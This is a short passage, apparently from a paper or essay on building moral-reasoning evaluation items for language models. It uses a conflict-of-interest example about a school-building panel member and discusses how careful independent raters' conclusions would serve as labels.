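Some laborious items may also involve more than arithmetic. Suppose Rosa sits on a panel choosing a builder for a school, and several pages of documents show that one bidder buys its materials from her husband's company. Many readers would miss the connection at first and see nothing wrong with her voting. Once they noticed it, most would probably agree that she should step aside. The difficulty is in seeing which facts matter morally, and a model that had learned about conflicts of interest only from one-sentence examples might or might not notice the connection.

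Even if 90 people out of 100 agree after reflection, they can still be wrong, and adding more raters would not rule that out. The labels on the laborious items would record what informed people conclude when they think carefully and independently, and a model's score would measure how well it reaches the same conclusions.
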